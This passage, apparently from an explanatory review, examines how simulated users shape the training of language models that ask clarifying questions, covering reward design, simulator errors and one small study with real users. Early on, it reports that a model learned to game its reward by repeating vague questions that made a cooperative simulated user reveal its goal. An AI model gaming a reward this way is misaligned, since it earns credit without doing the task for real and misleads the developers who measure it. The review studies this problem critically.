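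They also all use simulated users, whose behaviour can determine which questions are rewarded. In Deng and colleagues' early experiments, the simulated user was so cooperative that when asked "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?", it revealed the next part of its goal. The model soon learned to repeat such questions. The researchers fixed this by instructing the simulated user to be stricter and to answer vague questions with replies such as "No, that's all." They did not change the reward formula.

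A simulated user can also give the wrong answer to a good question. Li and colleagues tested small models in this role. In eight conversations checked by hand, a 7-billion-parameter model answered in line with its assigned intent every time, and a 3-billion-parameter model did so once. In one case, the model under training asked which expense the user meant, and the smaller simulator named research and development instead of administrative costs. Training with the smaller simulator lowered the ask rate on ambiguous questions from 87% to 46%. Real people also make mistakes, as shoppers did in Zou, Kanoulas and Liu's study.

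The opposite problem is a simulated user who knows too much. Chen and colleagues report that their model's accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, rose from 25.6% to 45.5% when they switched the simulated user to GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model. They interpret the gains from interaction as evidence that the model detects gaps in its information. But someone who asks a trivia question usually doesn't know the answer, and GPT-4o-mini scored 81% on the same questions by itself. Some of the improvement may have come from information a real user could not have supplied. Zhang and colleagues' simulated users also see the answer they are supposed to want. The researchers discarded replies that contained it, but a reply can strongly hint at the answer without stating it.

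Changing the simulated user after training can affect a model's score more than the choice of training method does. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4.1 as the user on τ²-Bench raised the InfoPO model's score from 0.173 to 0.215, while InfoPO's advantage over the best competing method on that benchmark was only about 0.01.

The need for a known goal limits which requests developers can train on. If someone wants a logo but hasn't settled on a style, developers can't write down a preference beforehand and reward the model for recovering it. Writing down the goal is much more realistic for a task such as exchanging shoes.

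Deciding how much to penalize questions is also hard to avoid. Berant and colleagues state their penalties openly and suggest that developers could later infer them from users' preferences or feedback. Deng and colleagues' reward doesn't subtract anything for the user's time, so it favors any question with a positive information gain, even if the user would rather skip it. In InfoPO, the weight on information has a similar role, and performance fell significantly when the researchers set it to 2 instead of 0.1 to 0.5.

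### One test with people

Of these methods, only Chen and colleagues' has results from real users. Eight people worked through mathematics problems with a missing premise, using the trained model and two others without knowing which was which. They gave about 500 judgements. They preferred the trained model to the reasoning model it was built from in 52% of comparisons, preferred the reasoning model in 20%, and rated the rest as ties. The trained model also reached the correct answer more often (59% against 31%) and in fewer turns (1.2 against 2.6). Its lead over an ordinary model that didn't reason at length was smaller, at 35% of preferences to 22%.

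This is some evidence that questions learned from a simulated user can help real people. But all eight participants belonged to the research group and knew the purpose of the study. Every problem was also missing a premise, so the participants never saw whether the model would answer a complete problem without asking.
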